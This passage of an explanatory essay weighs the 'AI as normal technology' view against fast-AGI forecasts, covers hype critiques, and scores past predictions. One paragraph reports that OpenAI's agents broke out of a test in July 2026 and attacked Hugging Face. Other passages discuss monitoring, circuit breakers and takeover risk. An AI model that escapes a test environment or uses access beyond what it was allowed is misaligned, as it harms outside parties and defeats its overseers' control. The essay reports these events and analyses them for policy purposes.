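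Narayanan sees the same pattern in companies where AI now writes nearly all the code. They release software moderately faster and still employ programmers, though many people had expected output to explode and programmers to become obsolete. It is unclear whether users are better off. Narayanan and Kapoor's list of essays in *At a glance* includes one from June 2026 which argues that AI won't replace software engineers.

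That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The gap between code and releases could be a lasting bottleneck, or a delay while companies learn to test and plan at the new speed. If it is a delay, releases should start to catch up with code over the next few years.

Some productivity gains from AI may never reach customers. Narayanan and Kapoor point to law and scientific research, where competition is so strong that people use AI mainly to keep up with one another. If both sides in a lawsuit use AI to file twice as many documents, the lawyers are more productive but neither client is better off.

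### Capability, power and resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow change partly because they think people can stay in control. They distinguish an AI system's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change its environment. A very capable system has little power if nobody gives it money, passwords or machines. Proponents of the superintelligence view doubt that anyone could keep such a system from acquiring power, so they concentrate on alignment, which would make a powerful system safe. Narayanan and Kapoor think alignment is a poor main defence and prefer to limit the system's power.

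They want firms to borrow methods from computer security and engineering, such as giving each system only the access its job needs, monitoring what it does, and installing circuit breakers that stop it when something looks wrong. They also expect firms to try a system on minor work before trusting it with anything important. If a robot robbed a shop because someone had told it to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible, the firm would stop using it.

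OpenAI's runaway agents of July 2026 are a problem for this view. Narayanan and Kapoor say that AI's risks come mainly from deployment, when people put a system to use, and much less from development. But those agents broke into Hugging Face from inside a test, before OpenAI had put them to use. On the other hand, Hugging Face detected the attack before OpenAI did, which supports what Narayanan and Kapoor have always said, that the best defences are at the places AI might attack.

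Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI will become much more capable than people who use AI. As a test, they predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained teams with simple software at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Scott Alexander replied that evolution never selected people for accurate forecasting, so there is no reason to think people are near the limit of what is possible. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that human ability comes from tools and training and can keep rising. That is true, but the prediction then depends on which tools the teams get. If they can consult the best AI, that AI can beat them only where their own contribution makes the answer worse, as it would in chess.

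These beliefs lead Narayanan and Kapoor to prefer resilience, which means preparing to limit the damage from whatever goes wrong. The main alternative is nonproliferation, which means trying to prevent a catastrophe by letting only a few actors control powerful AI. They think nonproliferation would be hard to enforce and would create single points of failure. In the 2000s, computer worms spread widely because so many people used Microsoft Windows. If only a handful of AI models were available, a flaw in one could do similar harm.

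Many of their proposals, including early warning systems, reports of AI incidents and protection for whistleblowers, would help whichever view is right. The dispute is over measures such as encouraging companies to release models that anyone can download and modify, which Narayanan and Kapoor admit could make a superintelligence harder to control. Resilience also works only if society survives the first serious failure and can learn from it, and people who fear a takeover deny that it would.

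### Where the two camps disagree

At a workshop in July 2025, the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini and one member each from the AI 2027 and "AI as Normal Technology" teams looked for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. The two teams then wrote Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025) with Carlini, who had brought them together.

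Both teams agree that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI" exists, by which they mean systems that can learn, adapt and work on their own at least as well as the best people, and do virtually everything people do, but faster and cheaper. They also agree that if companies built and deployed strong AGI within a decade, the result would not be normal. Such a system would be better than people at moving to new tasks as old ones were automated, so no human bottleneck would remain. The teams therefore agree about the top and bottom rows of the Amdahl's law table, but disagree about how long it takes to get from one to the other.

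The two teams share fairly modest expectations for this decade. They thought AI might match experts on nearly all existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, yet still be unable to book a flight to Paris reliably at the end of 2029. Their shared prediction that AI would not be able to discover new science independently by early 2029 already looks doubtful, because OpenAI's agents produced their Navier–Stokes proof in September 2026. Whether the proof counts as independent scientific discovery depends on whether mathematics is science and how much the agents relied on earlier human work.

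The most important disagreement is over whether anyone can build strong AGI in a laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor think a system has to learn a job partly by doing it, so the pace of progress will depend on hospitals, courts and firms, however fast laboratories work. AI 2027 predicts that companies will automate AI research first, then use the resulting systems to overcome the other obstacles. The AI 2027 team's median dates for strong AGI ranged from 2030 to 2035 when they wrote the essay. Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years.

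They also disagree about control. AI 2027 accepts that monitoring and limited access can manage weaker systems, but expects these safeguards to fail against much stronger ones.

Evidence about automated research should therefore matter to both teams, and Narayanan now gives it more weight than he did. The 2025 guide said the framework would apply even if AI learned to improve itself, though it acknowledged in a footnote that its authors were more likely to be wrong in that case. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to machine learning researchers in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) said the framework was correct "unless and until" there was a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. He still argued that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

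In September 2026 he responded to a chart from Anthropic on how much of its AI research Claude leads. He argued that handing tasks to AI doesn't mean automating the whole process, that automating the process doesn't guarantee faster progress, and that faster progress doesn't have to become an explosion. Even if AI did every task that people could specify, he expected people to keep doing the work between tasks, which is hard to describe but essential. But he also said that a fully closed loop could destroy the balance that keeps people in control, and that governments should consider regulating it. His position on this is close to Hyperdimensional's.

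### A workforce that does not wait

Earlier technologies spread slowly because people had to learn to use them. An AI system that could learn a job the way a new employee does would remove much of that delay. A firm could give the system the manual and a list of colleagues to ask, instead of redesigning its work around a tool. If the firm still hesitated, a new competitor staffed mostly by AI, with no old habits to change, could undercut it.

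In *AI is not a normal technology*, the blogger theahura (2026) says the one fundamental disagreement left is whether AI can come to do everything people do, only better. The blogger sees no reason why it couldn't, and suggests paying people to record themselves at work and training the next model on the recordings. The blogger also asks why AI couldn't manage other AI systems, which is the work Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more people to do.

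Recordings would miss some of what a good worker knows, and companies may not want to share them. A firm staffed by AI would also need customers, licences, insurance and someone who can be held legally liable. These obstacles are small for a company that sells software online and large for one that runs a hospital. So even if the objection is right, change would be very uneven, with some industries transformed in a few years and others changing only after new laws are passed.

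It is harder to say whether people will keep managing AI. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that market forces will keep people in charge, because badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be worth using. This argument holds only while people catch mistakes that another AI would miss. If AI supervisors became cheaper and more reliable than human ones, the same market forces would push people out, and only laws or deliberate choices would keep them in charge. Narayanan considers human bottlenecks essential for staying in control, and the 2025 guide describes the framework as much as a prescription as a prediction. Even if the prescription is right, competing companies may not follow it.

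### Williams on direction and speed

In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (November 2026), the philosopher Dan Williams tries to say how much a sensible sceptic has to concede. He points out that the superintelligence view makes three claims, about self-improvement, superintelligence and transformation, and that each combines a direction with a speed and a scale.

Williams leans towards scepticism himself. Dramatic changes are rare, so he thinks people should demand a lot of evidence before expecting the fastest transformation in history. But he says none of the sceptical arguments he knows is decisive. At most they show that self-improvement will be slower, superintelligence less powerful and more uneven, and social change more gradual. The best of them are consistent with AI heading in the direction its most excited observers describe.

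Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with two of the three claims. They expect AI to do a growing share of AI research and to transform society. They agree less with the claim about superintelligence, a concept they consider incoherent as people usually describe it, because they think people with good tools will keep up with AI in most fields.

Williams is right that agreement about direction matters, since governments can start preparing for more capable AI without first settling how fast it will come. But whether those preparations are enough depends on the speed of the change. A country can retrain accountants and rewrite its liability laws over thirty years, and Narayanan and Kapoor's plan for resilience depends on having about that much time. If the change took three years, most of the plan would still be under discussion.

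## The argument that talk of AGI serves those who promote it

A Quartz article about Narayanan and Kapoor's essay noted that a technology that takes decades to pay off won't help anyone raise billions in venture capital this quarter. Some critics think the incentive to promise quick results explains much of the talk about AGI. In their view, AGI is a vague goal that its promoters always describe as near. They argue that promises of abundance and warnings of extinction both make the companies building it seem enormously important, which wins those companies money and deference while the harm AI already does gets less attention.

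The critics include Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, who wrote *The AI Con* (2025), and the journalist Karen Hao, who wrote *Empire of AI* (2025) about OpenAI. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace the goal of AGI to older ideologies. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation, studies the power of technology companies. Some parts of their argument are much better supported than others, and even if all of it were correct, it would not show that AGI is far away.

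### Whether AGI is always vague and always near

The AI Now Institute says AI companies "constantly assert that AGI is months or weeks away". The sources it cites don't support this, since they include a claim that AGI could be as little as two years away and an estimate of five to ten years from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The institute's criticism of how AGI is defined is better supported. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed that AGI would exist once AI could generate $100 billion in profits, a standard that a company could meet by selling enough ordinary chatbots.

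AI Now also cites a 2025 survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, 76% of whom thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. This result is evidence against the companies' confidence at the time. But a researcher can doubt scaling and still expect AGI soon by another method, as some respondents to the Cybernews poll did.

In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) tries to explain why excitement about AGI lasts. "Deep hype" promises to transform civilisation at some undefined time, which is hard to check now, whereas ordinary hype centres on a product and fades when the product disappoints people. He lists nine uncertainties that sustain deep hype. Four concern what AGI means, what people would use it for, when it will come and how it would make money. The other five concern its effects on government, the economy, relations between states,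 human survival and ethics. These uncertainties let promoters make very different predictions. Sam Altman, for example, has said that after AGI the world "mostly goes on in mostly the same way", but has also promised abundance.

Some forecasts fit this description well. In September 2024 Altman wrote that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away, which could mean March 2030 (two thousand days) or the summer of 2038 (five thousand). But Shane Legg of DeepMind said in 2011 that AGI had a 50% chance of arriving by 2028, and he gave the same date in 2023. That date is now about two years away. Forecasts based on METR's time horizons are also testable within months.

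Belsunces Gonçalves goes too far when he treats AGI as a fiction on the grounds that it isn't technically feasible. Its feasibility is the main thing in dispute, and nobody can settle that by studying how its promoters talk.

### How expectations help to bring about what they predict

His paper draws on the sociology of expectations, which studies how statements about the future change what people do now. The sociologist Harro van Lente described how a promise becomes a requirement once enough people share it. If investors and rivals all expect a technology, a company that ignores it looks negligent. Jens Beckert, another sociologist, calls the stories that guide investors "fictional expectations". He means that nobody can know the future when they decide, not that the stories are false.

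Moore's law is the usual example of a self-fulfilling forecast. Chip makers expected the number of transistors on a chip to keep doubling, so they planned their factories and research around that pace, which helped them keep it up. A forecast of AGI could work similarly, because it persuades investors to pay for data centres and young researchers to enter the field, and both make AGI more likely. The belief that somebody else will build AGI anyway is especially powerful, because each company that acts on it gives the others a better reason to believe it. Altman used this reasoning in a 2015 email to Musk, before OpenAI existed.

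Expectations can attract money and effort, but they can't make a method work. In the 1980s the US government spent about a billion dollars on the Strategic Computing Initiative, a military programme to advance AI, and AI Now calls it a failure even by its own standards. A warning can also look like hype afterwards because people responded to it and prevented the disaster. A columnist for ITWeb compares warnings about superintelligence with the fear that computers would fail on 1 January 2000, which the columnist thinks made a repairable problem seem beyond human control. But the columnist also says the repair took substantial work.

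Critics who say both that AGI is a fiction and that talk of it is self-fulfilling face a difficulty. If the talk attracts enough money to produce AGI, the forecasts will have been right, whatever the motives behind them. The critics can avoid this difficulty by objecting to who decides how AI is used, an objection that would still stand if AGI arrived next year. AI Now, for example, argues that people who build AI become the accepted experts on hospitals and schools, while nurses and parents have to fight for a say in how those places use it.

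### Profiting from a claim that may be true

Nvidia sells more chips if people believe Jensen Huang when he says AGI has arrived. That is a good reason to give his word little weight, but not to conclude that AGI has not arrived.

Suppose a listener thinks a claim about AGI has a 20% chance of being true. If an executive would make the claim 90% of the time when it was true and 80% of the time when it was false, hearing it from the executive should raise the listener's estimate only to 22%. If an employee would lose money by making the same claim, and would make it 30% of the time when it was true and 5% of the time when it was false, hearing it from the employee should raise the estimate from 20% to 60%. The numbers are invented, but the example illustrates why people who warn at their own expense deserve more attention.

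Some people who warn about the dangers of AI have left jobs at the companies developing it. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could talk about these dangers without having to consider how this affected the company. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although he believed he would lose shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI later dropped this condition and he kept the shares, but he didn't know that would happen when he refused.

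*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) adds that in 2024 whistleblowers complained to the US financial regulator about OpenAI's staff agreements, alleging that they stopped employees from warning regulators about safety risks. A company that treated every warning as free advertising would have little reason to stop employees from giving them, though it might still want to choose which warnings the public heard.

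Leaving an AI company is not always a sacrifice. Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI and founded a company to build safe superintelligence that investors soon valued at $30 billion, and Anthropic's founders also left OpenAI over safety. Departures like Hinton's and Kokotajlo's are better evidence of sincerity, though sincere people can still be wrong about AI.

In *Foolhardy at best, and deceptive and dangerous at worst*, an extract from their book, Bender and Hanna accept that some of AGI's backers are "true believers", though they call claims of machine consciousness a sales tactic. They name Elon Musk and Marc Andreessen as investors who both expect AGI and fear that it could end humanity. They are wrong about Andreessen, who in 2023 called the idea that AI would decide to kill humanity a category error.

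### Why a company might advertise its own danger

AI companies may have reasons to emphasise the dangers of what they sell, although companies usually play such dangers down, as tobacco firms did. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) collects several of these reasons. Talk of extinction suggests to officials that the technology is powerful and that only the people who built it can help. It also lets a company ask for rules on future systems while avoiding rules on the ones it already sells. Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, adds that safety regulation could make it harder for new companies to compete, and that defence contractors benefit from the prospect of China winning a race to superintelligence.

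Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022 to 2023, but Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that talk of extinction caused the rise. They think it more likely that ChatGPT both attracted investors and made people more worried. They also point out that a company that frightens the public risks more regulation. One of the researchers works for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk.

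Their explanation of the investment is probably right, since people could try ChatGPT for themselves. The tobacco comparison is less convincing, because causing cancer only makes a cigarette worse, whereas a model that could help win a war sounds valuable to a general. Warnings about uncontrollable systems might impress officials and investors even if they put off ordinary customers.

In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post, Hao says the optimists and the pessimists both believe AGI is possible and coming soon, and both conclude that they must control it themselves. This describes how OpenAI and Anthropic began well, but it fits Yudkowsky poorly, because he wants nobody to build superintelligence.

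Gebru and Torres use the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, which wants to enhance human beings with technology, and longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the far future. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from the institute that Gebru founded, says these ideas are rooted in twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics, and that people building AGI use the language of safety to evade accountability. Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* questions whether the label is informative. It covers both Andreessen, who wants to speed AI up, and Yudkowsky, who wants to stop it, so it can't be used to predict what someone will do about AI.

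The history matters if old prejudices survive in current work. Bender and Hanna found that a 2023 Microsoft paper claiming that GPT-4 showed "sparks" of AGI took its definition of intelligence from an editorial defending *The Bell Curve*, a book that attributes differences in intelligence between racial groups mostly to genetics. The researchers removed the definition when Bender and Hanna pointed this out. But the motives of the people who first wanted to build AGI don't affect whether a machine can do an accountant's job.

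Jaiswal (2025) reports that Gebru and Torres also argue, in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, that engineers can't design proper safety tests for a system that is supposed to do everything, because nobody has decided what it is for. This argument doesn't depend on their claims about eugenics, and someone who fears an AI takeover could accept it entirely.

### Whether warnings of extinction distract from present harms

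In 2023 the journal *Nature* published an editorial telling people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether such talk makes people worry less about present problems.

Three online experiments in 2024 included 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. Some participants read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the writing similar across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely each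 was within ten years, and how much each would matter if it happened.

The headlines about extinction made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Their effect on views of immediate harms was less consistent:

| Rating of immediate harms | February, 3,000 people | May, 3,000 people | June, 4,800 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | Not reported | +0.12, not significant |
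| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | Not reported | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact if they happened (1 to 10) | Not reported | −0.42, just short of significant | +0.11, not significant |

"Significant" here means statistically significant after correcting for the number of hypotheses tested. The fall of 0.42 in May is the only result that supports the critics, and it did not recur in the larger June experiment. Participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

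These are good experiments on a narrow question. The participants were volunteers from a survey website, balanced for gender and political ideology but not a random sample of the public. They read a few headlines once, while the critics are concerned about the effect of years of coverage. Participants could also rate both kinds of risk highly, but a legislature has limited time for hearings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, concludes that the result is evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

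There is less evidence about institutions. Swoboda and colleagues note that in 2024 California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk, the reverse of what the critics feared. They accept that some trade-offs are real, since removing biased material from training data may do little to prevent an AI takeover. A better test would be to compare how committees, newspapers and charitable foundations divided their time and money before and after a surge of attention to extinction risk.

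People who warn about AI often worry about immediate harms as well as extinction. *Why They're Worried* (2023) reports interviews with experts who signed that year's open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Many of them did not clearly share the letter's fears about human extinction, and they spoke at length about immediate problems. If companies are using extinction to hold the public's attention, the tactic may not be very effective. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that concern rises more when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. Several of these researchers work for organisations that want to mobilise the public, which gives them a practical reason to find out which messages work, but also a campaign to promote.

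### Who promotes each account and who pays them

| Group | What its members tend to say | Where their money comes from | An interest that pulls the other way |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies | AGI is near, and we should help to build it | Customers and investors | Frightening claims invite regulation |
| Chip makers | AGI is near or already here | Sales to AI companies | Talk of a race with China encourages limits on exports |
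| Venture investors | AI will bring abundance if governments let it | Rising share prices | High expectations make new shares expensive |
| Safety non-profits | AGI may be near and could be catastrophic | Donors, many of them rich from technology | A slowdown could cost some donors money |
| Academic and civil-society critics | Talk of AGI hides present harms | Universities, foundations and books | AI companies offer grants and better-paid jobs |
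| Sceptical researchers | Present methods will not be enough | Universities, books and companies with rival methods | A sceptic who is proved wrong loses credibility |

Individuals don't always fit one row. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind and Anthropic, also helped to found the Future of Life Institute. Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Open Philanthropy, has invested in Anthropic too. Both men fund warnings about AI and could gain from its success. The warnings might serve their investments, or they might have invested in a company they considered careful, and their shareholdings can't show which. METR takes no payment from AI companies but relies on them for access.

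The critics also have funders. DAIR started in 2021 with $3.7 million from foundations that included Ford and MacArthur. That is tiny compared with the AI companies' budgets, but a grant that size can matter as much to a small institute as a billion dollars does to a large company.

Sceptics also have money and reputations at stake. Bender and Hanna's extract promotes their book, LeCun's company depends on investors who think language models are a dead end, and Marcus has argued for hybrid systems for decades. Companies that dislike regulation can also cite forecasts of slow change as a reason to delay it. None of this makes the sceptics wrong, just as Huang's chip sales don't make him wrong.

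Donors' beliefs about AGI don't reliably predict which side they fund in the American political fight over AI regulation. Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes state regulation of AI, started in 2025 with over $100 million in commitments. Its backers include Andreessen's firm and Greg Brockman of OpenAI, who expects AGI very soon. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. If warnings about AGI were simply good for the industry, its leading companies and investors would probably not be funding both sides.

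### Whether the warnings speeded up the race

In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* (2026), Marcus accuses the people who gave the loudest warnings about AGI of causing much of what they feared. He thinks most of them meant well, but argues that by saying language models would soon change the world, they gave AI companies free publicity and persuaded the White House that the models were critical to the nation's survival.

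Marcus's main example is a dispute between Anthropic and the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth. Amodei refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance or for autonomous drones with no person in the loop. Hegseth rejected those limits, and Altman signed a contract that Marcus considers weak and full of loopholes. Marcus suggests that Hegseth was so aggressive "perhaps in part" because of the hype. He also quotes the writer Casey Mock, who says the people issuing warnings expected politicians to respond sensibly to careful arguments and never considered what officials like Hegseth would do.

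Swoboda and colleagues make the best reply, which is about investment. Officials and investors had been using the products since 2022 and could see them improving, so they had reasons to want them that did not depend on Yudkowsky. A defence department would want software that finds targets or breaks into computers even if nobody had mentioned AGI. The warnings also had some of their intended effect, since Anthropic might not have existed to refuse Hegseth if its founders had not taken them seriously.

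Marcus's argument is much stronger for earlier years, when DeepMind found an early investor through Yudkowsky's institute and fear of Google helped launch OpenAI. There was no popular product then that could explain the investors' interest.

The charge could be true even if Marcus is wrong that AGI is still a long way off. If accurate warnings sped up the race, they would have shortened the time left to make AGI safe. That would be far worse than the harm false alarms may have done by making some companies richer than they deserved to be. People who now warn of imminent danger therefore have more reason than Marcus to ask who will act on their warnings, and how.

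### The comparison with religion

Hao told Scientific American that the quest for AGI is "a faith-based idea", not a scientific one. Lindsay compares it to prophecies of the end times, with a godlike machine, a few faithful who upload their minds to it, and a catastrophe for everyone else. Opponents of regulation also use religious language. Lindsay reports that Thiel has named Yudkowsky as a candidate for the Antichrist.

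The comparison can help explain why a belief attracts devoted followers and why they may keep it after a predicted date has passed, but it can't show that the belief is false. People also used apocalyptic language to describe nuclear war, which was a real danger.

It is more useful to ask whether believers say in advance what would change their minds. Kokotajlo and his colleagues publish dated forecasts and revise them as evidence comes in. Lindsay puts the chance of AGI by 2027, 2030 or 2041 at "approximately zero", mainly because he thinks that believers in AGI misunderstand what people are and that computers don't care about anything. No test score could count against those reasons, so his position is harder to correct than theirs.

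## How the forecasts of each side have fared

Since 2018, people on both sides of the AGI dispute have made many dated forecasts that are clear enough to score once the date has passed, though seldom about the same events.

### How to score a probability

The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

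Because the Brier score squares each error, forecasters can expect their best score when they state the probability they actually believe. A forecaster who believes something has a 70% chance of happening, and says so, will score 0.21 on average (0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49). If she says 100% to sound sure of herself, she will average 0.30, which is worse. Most public predictions about AGI don't include a probability, so they can't be given a Brier score.

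### The 2022 tournament and the expert panel

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, brought together 169 superforecasters and experts to forecast AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions, out of 172, whose answers are now known. One was when an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. An AI did so in July 2025, an outcome to which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%.

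The table adds three benchmarks on which language models also beat expectations. It gives the probability each group assigned to the actual result. The last row counts each result as a yes-or-no question.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
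| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average squared error | 0.82 | 0.58 |

Both groups would have scored better by answering 50% to every question. But the Olympiad result alone is weak evidence against their judgment, because a forecaster who gives 2.3% to each of 43 unrelated events should expect about one of them to happen. Someone who believed every optimistic claim about AI would also have scored perfectly on that question. The four results together are stronger evidence, but they are closer to one surprise than four because the same improvements in language models led to all of them.

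Across all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both overestimated progress in green technology, the experts by more. The experts predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters predicted $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts expected more progress in their own fields than superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen.

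Individual members of both groups did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. This is mildly encouraging for people who forecast AI by extending trends, but the rule did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. The rule could not predict a break in the trend, such as an intelligence explosion.

The institute has since set up a standing panel of experts. In its June 2026 report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert put AGI at 2050 and the median superforecaster at 2047. The report defines AGI as AI that is better than a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely, and would be later without that assumption. The institute says recent benchmark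 results suggest that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress, as in 2022. The 2050 forecast could still be right, because experts can underestimate test scores but correctly judge how little those scores mean for whole occupations.

### What enthusiasts expected of 2025

The website AI Digest asked 421 people to forecast AI progress in 2025. Most came from its newsletter and its followers on X, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results.

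| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; a human expert scores 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
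| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters did well on benchmarks, where their biggest error, on Cybench, was an underestimate. They were probably more optimistic about AI than almost anyone, yet revenue was nearly twice what they forecast. This was partly because the starting figure they saw used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The correct figure for the end of that year was about $6.4 billion, but even tripling that gives $19.2 billion, which is still too low.

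People who expected AGI by 2030 were no more accurate than people who expected it later. Epoch AI offers a good explanation, which is that someone can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly but still think AGI is far off because they consider benchmarks a poor guide to it. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize who has argued that AGI is decades away, disagrees with the AI 2027 team mainly about how well benchmarks predict AGI.

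### Kokotajlo's two scenarios

Daniel Kokotajlo wrote "What 2026 Looks Like" in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. Scott Alexander, writing in Astral Codex Ten, thinks a reader who didn't check its date could take it for a garbled but basically reasonable history of the years up to 2025. He lists three errors. Kokotajlo predicted that the US would restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and that an AI would beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. Kokotajlo also overestimated AI's effect on society, expecting a wave of AI propaganda that didn't come.

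Alexander isn't a neutral judge, since he helped to write Kokotajlo's next scenario, AI 2027. People may also remember one good scenario from 2021 and forget the bad ones. The accuracy of AI 2027 is a better test of whether Kokotajlo was lucky.

The AI 2027 team graded its own forecasts for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February 2026. Overall, progress on the measures with numerical predictions was about 65% as fast as the scenario had forecast, and most of the other predictions were on pace. As predicted, agents that run errands on a computer appeared but struggled to find users. The race between American companies was closer than in the scenario, with a lead of up to two months instead of three to nine.

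The scenario came out in April 2025, and its takeoff spans 2027, about 21 to 33 months later. Dividing those figures by 0.65 gives 32 to 51 months, which puts the takeoff between late 2027 and mid-2029. The team then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, which moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

The average hides large differences. The scenario predicted that models would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* calls actual progress on that benchmark surprisingly slow. Second Thoughts pointed out that uplift, the amount by which AI speeds up programmers, had reached only 17% of the predicted level, and that benchmarks and data centres made up much of the 0.65. AI Futures Project replied that the 17% grade was arguably too harsh. The team had learned from METR's trial, in which AI slowed developers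 down, that its starting estimate for early 2025 was too high, so real improvement during the year barely showed in the grade. That is a fair defence of the forecast rate of change, but the scenario still overestimated how useful the tools were.

Revenue was 80% of the forecast in February and later exceeded it. By August the team estimated the overall pace at 70% to 90% of the scenario's.

### Executives' dates

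Executives have a worse record, at least on the dates that have passed. Elon Musk said in April 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single person by about the end of 2025. That date passed without such a system, on almost any definition. Dario Amodei said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. This had not happened across software as a whole by that September, but AI now writes nearly all the code at some companies, so Amodei was right about the direction but too early on the date.

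Anthropic's largest forecast, that "powerful AI", Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter", would arrive by early 2027, is close to its deadline. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for making a prediction, but says the forecast should have been more precise, with intermediate predictions that people could check sooner, and is unlikely to come true. In November 2026 one of Anthropic's founders was still citing METR's conclusion that AI can't on its own make the most important contributions to training a model, which a system that meets Amodei's description presumably could do.

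Leopold Aschenbrenner's forecasts of 2024 have a mixed record so far. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*, from mid-2026, marks him wrong for expecting secret algorithms to give the US a durable lead, because Chinese models were only three to six months behind. It also finds AI revenue well short of his projection, and leaves open his main forecast, that models would do an AI researcher's work by 2027.

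### Brooks and Marcus

On 1 January 2018, Rodney Brooks made his scepticism easy to check by publishing a long list of dated predictions about self-driving cars, robots, AI and space travel. He promised to review them every January until 2050. He correctly predicted that driverless taxis would spread much more slowly than car companies were promising. He also predicted that no robot would be as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048.

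Brooks made many of his predictions in the form "no earlier than" some year. Such a prediction can fail only if the event happens early, so a cautious forecaster is right for every year in which nothing happens. Brooks also predicted that by 2027, but not before 2023, the field would agree on the next big thing after deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers). Language models became the next big thing in that period, so he got the date right, but he did not foresee what would arrive. Language models are a product of deep learning, and researchers had published the design behind them in 2017.

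Gary Marcus published an essay titled "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in March 2022. As a forecast of what models would be able to do, it was badly wrong. His forecasts for 2024 were more specific and mostly right for that year. They included price wars, no robust fix for models' false statements, and either no GPT-5 or a disappointing one. He also expected only modest profits and modest lasting adoption by companies, a forecast that looks less accurate as revenue has grown.

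In 2022 Marcus also offered to bet Musk $100,000 that AGI wouldn't exist by the end of 2029. Musk would have won if AI managed three of five tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen and turning written mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. Musk never accepted. AI has come close to managing the proof task, since OpenAI's model translated a very long proof in 17 hours, but it still seems unlikely to manage the cooking task by the deadline. Marcus does have a bet with Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, on whether AI will be able to do eight of ten difficult tasks by the end of 2027.

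### How the AI Futures Project's dates moved

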